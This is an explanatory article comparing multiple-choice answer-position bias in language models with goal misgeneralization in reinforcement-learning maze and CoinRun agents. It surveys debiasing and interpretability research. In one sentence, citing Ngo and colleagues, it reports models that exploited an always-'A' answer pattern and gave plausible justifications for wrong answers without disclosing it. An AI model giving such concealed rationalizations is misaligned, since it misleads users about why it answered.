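# Answer-position preferences in language models and their likeness to location goals in reinforcement learning

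## What a location proxy is, and the ways an answer can have a position

Language models that answer multiple-choice questions often favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list, regardless of its content. Researchers call this selection bias. A failure that looks similar occurs in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent can learn to head for the place where the reward used to be, as in the standard example of a mouse in a maze.

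### Cheese in the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese, with only the pixels of the screen as input. The network was trained on 100,000 mazes, too many to solve by memorizing routes, and in every one the cheese lay in the upper right corner. When the researchers then put the cheese at a random spot, the network still steered the mouse through unfamiliar mazes, but to the upper right corner rather than to the cheese.

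Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour learning one goal over the other. The corner is a location proxy, a learned target defined by a place that coincided with the intended target during training. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues infer the agent's goal from its behaviour and acknowledge that another objective might explain the same runs.

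This can happen even when the corner predicts the reward imperfectly. In another experiment, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better in fully randomized mazes, but location remained a proxy "until the region is quite large".

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later measured this in fifteen of the same networks. Each had trained with cheese somewhere in the top-right n × n squares of a 25 × 25 grid, with n running from 1 to 15. The networks for n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. The n = 5 network reached the cheese in about 71% of 5,239 runs where the cheese lay outside its training region and the agent came to a fork between the route to the cheese and the route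 to the corner. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. In every network from n = 3 to n = 15, a greater distance between cheese and corner went with a lower chance of reaching the cheese, so location still had some influence when the training region covered much of the map.

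Another way to weaken the proxy is to move the cheese out of the corner occasionally. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a simpler grid maze with the cheese usually at the top left. Standard training kept producing corner-seeking agents until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

Their theorem explains how that can happen. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it accepts the corner-seeker. The theorem shows that such an agent can survive training, but doesn't establish whether a given network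 will become one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that keep replaying the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the optimum. These methods produced cheese-seekers in this maze even when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of levels.

### CoinRun: a place or a direction

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In the training levels that Langosco and colleagues built, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin lay at a random reachable spot, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

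In an ordinary level, either a location proxy ("go to the end wall") or a directional proxy (a learned tendency to move one way, whatever lies there) would produce that run. The two lead to different behavior only if the agent can get past the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent kept moving right.

When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin far less often in the test levels, and more randomization helped further. The 2% figure does not carry over to other environments, since the threshold in the corner maze was 10%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the CoinRun experiment tested no share between zero and 2%.

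Measuring this failure requires a baseline, because an agent running right will often hit a coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that only moved right, with jumps, got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava plausibly accounts for the gap, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues had likewise compared their agents with a policy that could not see the coin. Multiple-choice tests need the same kind of baseline, since a model that always answers A scores 25% on a balanced four-option test.

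### When such proxies arise

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization:

- The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Without that diversity the agent tends to memorize sequences of actions, and in new conditions it simply fails.
- Some proxy must go along with the intended objective in training and come apart from it afterwards.

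Both conditions are necessary for the failure, but together they do not guarantee it. Whether it occurs also depends on inductive bias, which is whatever the network and the training algorithm make easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the real objective when the proxy uses simpler features or yields reward more often along the way. Their paper also offers a formal test for telling a goal-directed agent from a fixed policy.

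It is hard to predict which feature will be easiest. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not in shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second. An agent's target therefore depends on its whole training history, and identifying it requires an experiment that separates the candidate features.

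In supervised learning, where a network learns from inputs paired with correct outputs, a close relative of the proxy is the shortcut, a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of an image and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location instead of shape.

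Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcuts, which are learned rules for producing outputs, from proxy goals, which are learned but mistaken standards of success that an agent can work towards from many starting points. At first sight, a model that answers a question with one letter looks more like the star-sorter than the mouse.

### The coordinates of an answer

A corner of a maze is easy to point to. The position of an answer is less simple, because an answer has several positions at once. Consider this prompt:

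```
Question: Which planet is nearest the Sun?
(A) Venus
(B) Mercury
(C) Mars
(D) Earth
Answer: (
```

Each option has five coordinates. Its label is the symbol attached to it. Two coordinates give its slot, or place in the list, one counted from the start and the other from the end. Its context position is where its text lies in the whole prompt, counted here in words, with each label as one word. Its content is what it says.

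| Content | Label | Slot from the start | Slot from the end | Context position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | A | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Mercury | B | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Mars | C | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Earth | D | 4 | 1 | 15 |

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with B, Mercury. It may have picked Mercury for its content, or it may favour the letter B, the second slot, the third slot from the end, or text about two-thirds of the way through the prompt. Swapping Mercury with another option, Earth, shows whether the choice follows the content. The swap cannot separate the other four explanations, because in an ordinary prompt an option's label, its slot counted from the start, its slot counted from the end and its position in the text all change together.

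*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) placed the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn and found that some models avoided D. The paper noted that its design could not show whether those models were avoiding the letter or the last position.

Other edits loosen the ties:

- Reassigning the letters, so that the list runs C, A, D, B from top to bottom, changes the labels and leaves the slots and context positions alone.
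- Adding a fifth option at the bottom changes every existing option's slot from the end. Its label, slot from the start and context position stay as they were.
- Putting a paragraph of unrelated text before the question changes only the context positions.

A permutation test uses edits of the first kind. It repeats the same question with the contents moved between slots, or the labels reassigned, to see whether the model's choice follows the content, the slot or the label.

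*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions* (2026) examined where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. With lettered options, Llama models favoured A in most settings, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek variants leaned towards B. Without letters, the correct answer shifted towards first place across models. This shift shows that letters can affect placement separately from order, although writing a question is a different task from answering one.

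### How a language model reads the list

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It produces longer text by adding a token and repeating the step. With the prompt above, the next token should be a letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) notes that evaluators can often take the answer directly from the probabilities for that token.

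The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes the usual method, which combines a vector for the token's identity with an encoding of its position in the context. Many current models supply the positional information later, inside the attention step. Either way, the model receives each token's context position directly, but it has to infer from the text that Mercury is the second item in a list.

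The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets one token's vector take in information from other tokens. The network computes a query for the receiving token and a key for every token it can draw on, and tokens whose keys match the query better contribute more. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned weights. A feed-forward step then processes each vector separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that both steps add their results to the vector already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

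The models discussed here also have a causal mask, which stops each token from using information from later ones. During training, a model predicts the next token at every point in a text, and without the mask it could look ahead at that token, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains.

The mask makes the options in a list unequal even before any learned preference for a letter has an effect. When the model processes "Venus", it has no access to the other three planets, but when it processes "Earth", it can use all four. Only the last position in the prompt, the open bracket, has access to everything, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes how the model's next token comes from that position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the mask by itself biases attention towards earlier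 positions, and that common positional encodings counteract this by weakening attention over distance.

The model also has to output "B" rather than "Mercury". Connecting the chosen content with its label is called symbol binding, and a model that knows the right planet can still fail at it.

### Which coordinate, and is it like a corner?

When a model keeps choosing the same position, one has to ask which coordinate the preference follows before asking whether this is like a reinforcement learning agent heading for a corner of a map.

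Whether an answer preference resembles a location proxy depends partly on where it came from. A location proxy forms when place and reward happen to coincide in training. Some answer preferences need no such coincidence. A model may favour "A" because that token is common in English, and the causal mask treats early and late text differently whatever the training data contain. Other preferences do come from a coincidence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites language models that picked up on the pattern in a prompt where the correct answer had always been "A", and then gave plausible reasons for wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Training a model on questions whose correct answer is always in the same place is even more like the maze case. Even then, the mouse has to find a route to its corner through a maze it has never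 seen, while the model may need to produce only one token.

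## Separating a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list

A model that keeps answering A may prefer the letter A or the first place in the list. Researchers use six common edits of the prompt to find out which, but each edit leaves some variables confounded.

| Edit | What it separates | What stays tied |
|---|---|---|
| Move the correct content to each slot | The correct content from its position | Label, slot from the start, slot from the end, context position |
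| Shuffle the labels | Label from slot | Slot from the start, slot from the end, context position |
| Remove the labels | Takes the label away altogether | Slot from the start, slot from the end, context position |
| Rotate all the contents | Every content from its position | Label, slot from the start, slot from the end, context position |
| Reverse the numbering | Label from slot, best at the two ends of the list | Slot from the start, slot from the end, context position |
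| Add options at the bottom | Slot from the end from the rest | Label, slot from the start, context position |

### Moving the correct answer

The simplest edit puts the correct content in the same slot on every question. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied 20 models of that time and made this edit on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. Four of the models scored as follows (accuracy in %):

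| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |

Meta's open model llama-30B normally scored 14 points below OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, but it outscored gpt-3.5-turbo when every correct answer was at A. Llama-30B had gained no knowledge, but it tended to choose A. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

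Zheng and colleagues put one number on this imbalance. The recall of a letter is the share of questions with the correct answer at that letter that the model gets right. Their measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of the recalls:

RStd = √[((r_A − r̄)² + (r_B − r̄)² + (r_C − r̄)² + (r_D − r̄)²) / 4]

Here r̄ is the mean of the four recalls. An RStd of zero means that the model does equally well wherever the correct answer is placed. The four llama-30B accuracies in the table give an RStd of 9.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the benchmark's original order. Counting how often a model picks each letter would be simpler, but it would make a good model look biased on a benchmark with many correct answers at C.

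The same edit can also show whether content matters at all. Suppose a model ignores what the options say and chooses the four slots at rates q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄. Its accuracy is then q₁ when the correct answer is in slot 1, q₂ when it is in slot 2, and so on. The rates sum to 1, so the four accuracies also sum to 1, however uneven the rates are, and any excess over 1 comes from the model's use of content.

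*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) applied this sum-to-one test to 400 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. The models saw the four options without the question, which left little besides the habit to influence their answers.

- Amazon's Nova Pro had accuracies summing to 1.085, which is compatible with guessing.
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 1.427, although it chose the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 12.2% with the answer at A and 65.0% with the answer at D.
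- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 2.009 and chose the four slots almost evenly.

Sonnet therefore had a strong positional preference, but its answers also depended on the content. A sum of 1 does not prove that a model ignored the content, since a model that favours particular wrong options can also score 1 or less.

Without the edit, a model's answering habit can be mistaken for knowledge. Ovcharov found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the larger set of 8,128 questions from the same examination, again without seeing the questions. Guessing would be expected to score 25%. The model answered A 92% of the time, and A is the correct answer more often than the other letters in this examination. That habit alone would have scored 28.7%.

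None of these figures distinguishes a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list. Sonnet's 45% may reflect a preference for D or for the end of the list.

### Shuffling the labels

Randomly reassigning the letters separates the two preferences. Over many shuffles, each letter appears in every slot, so a preference for a slot affects the recall for every letter equally. A preference for a letter still makes recall differ between letters.

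Zheng and colleagues found that shuffling the option letters hardly changed gpt-3.5-turbo's imbalance on MMLU, which went from 5.5 to 5.1. This suggested that the model preferred certain letters rather than certain places in the list. But shuffling also lowered the model's accuracy by 3.3 points, so it had changed more than which letter went with which place.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, were less persuaded. They moved each option together with its letter in 11 models and found that the change in RStd varied too widely between models to rule out a slot preference. They also replaced A to D with symbols that have no familiar order, such as $ and &. Accuracy fell in every model and most became more biased, so selection bias can occur without alphabetic labels.

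A cleaner design comes from Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, who ran each question twice and counted how often the two runs ended in different answers. They compared three ways of changing the second run:

- reversing the labels and leaving the contents in place;
- reversing the order of the options, with each label travelling with its content;
- reversing the contents under labels that stay in place.

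A model that prefers a letter chooses different content when only the labels move, but the same content when each label moves with its content. A model that prefers a place in the list does the opposite. Both models choose different content when the contents move and the labels stay fixed, so this common version of the test cannot distinguish between them.

The contrast is sharpest on Winogrande, a benchmark with two options per question. These are the shares of questions on which the answer changed, for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model:

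| Model | Labels reversed | Options reversed with their labels | Contents reversed under fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100.0% |

The 7B model nearly always chose the same slot, while the 13B model nearly always chose the same letter. All three scored between 44% and 49%, close to chance, so the content of the answers did little to counter a preference for position. Still, two models from the same family had opposite preferences on the same task with the same prompt.

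Elsewhere the differences were smaller. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 changed their answers more often when the options moved than when the labels did. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 31.0% of its answers when the options moved and 24.2% when the labels did. The two larger Llama 2 models were more sensitive to labels in 9 of 12 combinations, mostly by narrow margins.

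### Removing the labels

Another way to remove the letter's influence is to list the options without labels and have the model choose by content. Any remaining imbalance must come from the slot or the context position. When Zheng and colleagues did this, the RStd of gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 1.0. Across all 20 models, it fell by an average of 6.4 points.

Zheng and colleagues attributed the imbalance to the letters because it persisted when the letters moved to other slots and mostly vanished when they were removed. They called the cause token bias, meaning that a model gives certain label tokens extra probability before it takes the content into account. They also found slot preferences, but these varied irregularly between models and tasks. In llama-2-13B, removing the labels raised the imbalance from 7.5 to 9.6 on MMLU and from 6.0 to 11.5 on ARC, a set of school science questions.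 They suggest that the two preferences had been partly cancelling each other.

This argument has a weak point, because removing the labels also changes how the researcher determines the model's answer. With labels, Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities that an open model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D. Without labels, they chose the option whose full text had the highest likelihood after adjusting for length. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they checked one generated token with labels and had the model write out an entire option without them. The drop in RStd could come from the missing letters or from the change in method.

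Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Look at the Text* that the method of reading a model's answer can by itself make a large difference. They kept the option letters, told each model to reply with a single letter, and compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer in the text the model went on to write. In Google's Gemma 7B, the two disagreed on 56.8% of questions, partly because the model tended to begin by repeating the word "Answer:". Its written answers had a much smaller recall imbalance than its first-token answers and varied less when the options were reordered. In Mistral 7B, which usually started with the letter, the two disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, and the written answers were no more stable than the first-token answers.

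What Alzahrani and colleagues call hybrid scoring can control for this. It keeps the labels in the prompt but compares the likelihoods of the answers' contents. If hybrid scoring lowered the imbalance as much as removing the labels does, the readout, not the letters, would be responsible.

### Rotating the contents

Moving only the correct answer does not systematically vary where the wrong options appear. A rotation shifts each option's text down one slot and moves the last to the top. In a four-option question, four runs place each text at every letter once, whereas testing all possible orders takes 24.

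*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of such a cycle. The question is what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, so it was right once and wrong three times. In the three rotations where heat was not at A, heat received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option at A received the rest. The model clearly favored the correct answer to some degree, but it favored the first option more.

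Over a full rotation, a question with a stable answer adds the same number of choices to every letter, so only questions whose answer flips can make the letter totals uneven. If 30% of four-option questions flip, and the model chooses A in 45% of its answers to those, its overall rate for A is 31%. The 6-point excess over an even 25% is the flip rate, 0.3, times the 20-point excess among the flipping questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that, across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate correlated with accuracy and with the model's uncertainty, while the skew among flipping questions correlated with the estimated prior over option symbols. A model can therefore flip often without favouring any letter, or strongly favour one letter but seldom change its answer because of it.

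Rotating the contents of the answers cannot show whether a model prefers a letter or a place in the list, because each letter always keeps the same place. This hardly matters for correcting answers. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) noticed that a question-answering system had chosen D on 22 of 50 questions. Without needing to know which preference the system had, he had it answer each question under three arrangements of the contents and took a majority vote, which changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%.

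The options must also differ from question to question. Zhang (2026) notes in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* that some image-recognition tests list the same classes in the same order for every image. The first slot then always holds "annual crop", so a model that favours that slot may just be favouring that class.

### PriDe: estimating the prior and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues turned rotation into a correction called PriDe. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a label is proportional to two things multiplied together:

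P(label) ∝ prior(label) × belief(content at that label)

The prior does not depend on how the contents are arranged, and the belief does not depend on where a content stands.

Suppose a model has a prior of 0.4 for the letter A and 0.2 for each other letter, and assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct content and 0.2 to each wrong one. If the correct content is at A, the product for A is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the product for each of the other three options is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The total is 0.28, so A gets 0.16 / 0.28 = 57%. If the correct content is at B, A and B both have a product of 0.08, because A's higher letter prior offsets the higher probability of B's content.

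| Correct content at | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **57.1%** | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| B | 33.3% | **33.3%** | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| C | 33.3% | 16.7% | **33.3%** | 16.7% |
| D | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | **33.3%** |

The model believes in the correct content twice as strongly as in any other, but away from A it only reaches a tie.

PriDe recovers the prior without using the correct answers. It takes the logarithm of each observed probability, which turns the product into a sum, and averages the logarithms for each letter over the rotations. Each answer appears once at every letter, so the belief terms contribute the same amount to each letter's average, and the averages differ only because of the prior. In the example, exponentiating the averages gives 0.381 for A and 0.191 for each other letter. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 0.4 and 0.2, which match the prior used in the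 example.

Dividing any row of the table by this prior and rescaling gives back the 40% belief in the correct content. Averaging the probabilities of the correct content over the four rows gives 39.3%, which is close but not exact. Zhang points out that, in general, averaging logarithms, unlike averaging probabilities, cancels a slot effect that adds to the model's scores.

PriDe rotates the options in only a small sample of questions, averages the priors it estimates from them, and divides the model's answer probabilities on the remaining questions by that average. With a 5% sample and four options, this takes 1.15 times the compute of a normal run, compared with 4 times for rotating every question. PriDe cut the RStd of llama-30B on MMLU from 8.5 to 3.6, while full rotation cut it to 3.2. In llama-2-70B, which already had little imbalance, PriDe raised RStd from 4.1 to 5.7.

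PriDe's success does not show that the preference is for the letter. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their prior includes both letter and slot preferences, because each letter keeps its usual slot throughout the rotation. In the example, the doubled weight could come from a preference for the letter A or for the first slot, and the table would be the same. Telling the two apart requires relabelling the options. If the letters ran C, A, D, B from top to bottom, a letter preference would move the extra weight to the second option, while a slot preference would leave it on the first.

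### Reversing the numbering

A simple way to relabel a long numbered list is to number it in reverse, so that the first of 160 candidates gets 160 and the last gets 1. If a model favours small numbers, its choices should then move towards the bottom of the list, but if it favours early places, they should stay near the top. The test works best for preferences at the ends of the list, since labels near the middle barely change. It doesn't separate a preference for early slots in the list from a preference for early positions in the context.

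In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) used this control with open models from several families and lists of up to 160 candidates. With normal numbering, the models chose early candidates far more often than late ones, although the correct answers were spread evenly. On a diagnosis task built from hospital records, Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth of a 160-candidate list 81% of the time. The preference for early candidates persisted under reversed numbering, on this task and two others. Lin and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates causes the preference.

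That is stronger evidence of a preference for a place in the list than any result from 2023, at least for long lists. The labels in a four-option question are a few very common letters, while the labels in these lists are 160 numbers, and a model may well have no strong preference for 17 over 43.

### Changing the number of options

Adding a fifth option, E, at the bottom of the list tests whether a model that favours D prefers the last position. If it does, its choices should move to E. If they stay at D, the model may prefer either the letter or the fourth position, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

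Changing the number of options also changes the difficulty of the question. Lin and colleagues found that models chose candidates near the front of the list more often as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 160, but accuracy also fell. On HotpotQA, where the task was to pick out the relevant passage, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 95.3% to 62.2%. Prompt length was not the main reason, since adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed its accuracy on this task by at most 2 points. Having more candidates may make the model less certain, which lets a weak position preference affect more of its choices. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes a similar problem with a benchmark that went from four options to ten and added harder questions at the same time, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to either change.

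In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) instead cut each list down to the model's top few choices, kept these in their original order, and took the remaining order sensitivity as evidence of positional bias. The letters also stayed in order, so Zheng and colleagues objected that this design could not separate a preference for a place from a preference for a letter.

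### Why the results disagree

*GYROval*, a 2026 benchmark of cultural values, still lists as contested whether models prefer an option's label or its place in the list. Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret the results of changing the labels. Besides shuffling the letters, Zheng and colleagues replaced A/B/C/D with a/b/c/d and with 1/2/3/4. The imbalance in gpt-3.5-turbo's answers did not fall much, and they took this as evidence of a preference for the label. Ovcharov made nearly the same replacement and took a similar result as evidence against one. In Ovcharov's test, Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. Its rate for the last option varied more, from 31.0% with digits to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters, and Ovcharov calls the bias "positional first and token-dependent second".

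Replacing the labels is not enough to support either conclusion. Latin A, Cyrillic А and the digit 1 are different tokens, so an aversion that persists after the replacement is unlikely to depend on one token. But each is the first symbol of a familiar series and also labels the first option, so the replacement can't separate an aversion to first symbols from an aversion to the first place in the list.

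The result also depends on the measure. For two versions of GPT-3.5 five months apart, RStd suggested a preference for the label, while the answer changes that Wei and colleagues counted suggested a preference for the slot on all six of their benchmarks. Both results can be right. Suppose a model favours each of the four slots on a quarter of the questions. Reversing the options would change many of its answers, but its recalls would be nearly even because the four preferences cancel in the totals. RStd detects only a preference that has the same direction on most questions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe a positional bias like the one in this example, whose direction depends on the question.

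The effect of removing the letters can also depend on the task. When models answered questions, removing the letters usually made their choices more balanced. When models write questions, the letters seem to reduce a preference for putting the correct answer first. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions* found a shift toward the first place without letters, and the shift remained after accounting for differences between models. However, a model writing a question may put the correct answer first because it works out that answer before any wrong ones.

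The simplest way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that models have both preferences, with relative strengths that depend on the model, the length of the list and the readout. The opposite habits of the two Llama 2 models fit this explanation, as does a result that *Rigel-Ladon* cites, in which a language model choosing among 20 options favoured some labels and some list positions.

A small set of prompts can measure both preferences at once. Suppose an option's score is the sum of a content term, a letter term and a slot term. Rotating the contents and the letters independently gives 4 × 4 = 16 prompts for a four-option question, in which every content appears with every letter in every slot exactly once. Averaging the log-probabilities by letter then isolates the letter term, and averaging them by slot isolates the slot term. The method assumes that the three terms add, but gpt-3.5-turbo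 lost accuracy when the letters were shuffled, which suggests that an unnatural order also weakens the influence of the content.

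## How a model turns a chosen option into a letter

A model that selects Mercury in the planets question still has to output the letter B. This step, called symbol binding, appears to use the option's position in the list. The network scores the options, marks the selected one as the second item, and then retrieves the letter for the second item. A preference for a letter and a preference for a position can therefore affect the same computation at different points.

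### From four scores to one slot

Wong and colleagues traced these steps in two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 28 layers and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with 36. They used 2,365 four-option school science questions and 100 questions that need no knowledge, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?"

The main tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the vector at one token in one layer. A successful probe shows that the fact is easy to read from the vector, but the model may not be using it.

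The first probe took the vector at the line break after each option and predicted whether the model would choose that option. It did poorly in early layers and well from the middle layers on. After training on the science questions alone, it also picked out the right option in every colour question, from layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen. The models seem to judge each option as soon as they have processed it. They can't always do this, because the causal mask hides later text. They have to judge the options later if the question comes after them, or if it asks which number is closest to the average of all four.

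A second probe predicted which of the four options was correct from vectors at positions after the whole list. It succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". At the answer prompt, it performed poorly until the late layers, where it improved sharply.

In an ordinary prompt, the second option is also option B, so this probe could have been picking up either fact. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, left the contents in order, and scored the same probe in two ways without retraining it:

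| Where the probe takes its vector | Predicting the winner's slot | Predicting the winner's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Strong in the middle layers | Fails in every layer |
| Answer prompt, late layers | Fails close to the output | Close to perfect |

The probe can read the position of the chosen option first, and its letter only shortly before the model has to produce it. Every list had four options, so the probe can't show whether the model counts positions from the start or from the end.

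The two models also represent the list differently. The vectors at the four labels form separate clusters in both, but shuffling the letters rearranged the clusters substantially in Qwen and much less in Llama. Llama's representation mostly follows list order, while Qwen's mixes list order with alphabetical order. In a model like Qwen, shuffling the letters may disturb the slot code as well as the labels, which would complicate the behavioural tests that use shuffling to separate the two.

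### Does the network use the slot?

Activation patching tests whether a signal affects the output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with different answers, copies a vector from the first run into the second, and checks how far the output moves towards the first prompt's answer. Wong and colleagues measured this as

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit of the first prompt's answer: in the second run with the patch, in the second run without it, and in the first run. If the logit is 10 in the first run, 4 in the second and 7 after patching, faithfulness is 0.5.

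They patched the part of the vector that the second probe uses. At the line break after the last option, where the winning slot was easy to read, the patch had almost no effect. At the open bracket, the last token before the answer, faithfulness rose sharply, to above 1. The early slot signal may be a by-product, or the network may hold the same information in places that the patch did not change.

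The scores of the individual options did affect the answer. In this test, the two prompts differed by a swap of either two labels or two contents, and the researchers copied only the single direction that the first probe uses. When they matched options by label, faithfulness in Llama was 0.87 after a label swap and 0.75 after a content swap, and in Qwen it was 0.45 and 0.38. When they matched options by content, faithfulness was close to zero or negative.

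Wong and colleagues interpret this as a component tied to the label. A simpler interpretation is that the model chooses whichever option carries the high score, then outputs that option's letter. Matching by content copies a high score onto an option that already had one, so nothing should change. Matching by label puts the high score on a wrong option, and the model outputs the letter of that option.

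*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of locating concepts inside networks, has a more direct test of the slot. Suppose the first prompt has the letters A to D and its second option is correct, while the other prompt has the letters Q, Z, R and X and its fourth option is correct. Copying features from the other prompt into the first gives different results depending on what they encode:

- If they encode the winning slot, the model should output D, the letter of the fourth option in the first prompt.
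- If they encode the winning letter, it should output X.

D isn't the correct answer to either prompt, so a model that outputs it must have combined a slot from one prompt with the letters of the other. On science questions, with the features that worked best, the output matched the slot prediction in 88% of tests in Google's Gemma 2 and 84% in Llama 3.1. For features that encode the letter, the figures were 94% and 99%.

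### Heads that look up the letter

The idea of a lookup by slot comes from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU when it had to give the letter and 32% when the researchers compared the likelihoods of the answer texts. The large version scored 68% and 65%, respectively. The smaller model could identify a few answers by the likelihood of their text but could not give the matching letters.

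In the large model, 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Some of these heads, called correct letter heads, attend from the last token of the prompt to the label of the correct option and raise the logit of that letter.

The label "B" comes before the word "Mercury", so the causal mask keeps information about Mercury out of B's vector. That vector therefore can't show that B is the correct option, and a correct letter head needs a query that carries this information. Lieberum and colleagues found other heads, which they called content gatherers, that attend to the text of the correct option and carry information from it to the last token. A correct letter head can then form a query that amounts to "second item", match it with the key at the second label, and copy the letter there.

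The researchers could compress the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without weakening their effect. In that space, the keys for the four labels sat at the corners of a tetrahedron. Four points need at least three dimensions to all be equally far apart, so the heads seem to use little information beyond which label is which.

To find out what the three dimensions represent, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts. Replacing the line breaks with semicolons made little difference. With random capital letters as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, which suggests that the dimensions encode partly an item's place in the list and partly the identity of the letters A, B, C and D. With numbers as labels, the model did badly even without intervention. The prompts also varied in length, which is evidence against the heads relying on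 a fixed position in the context.

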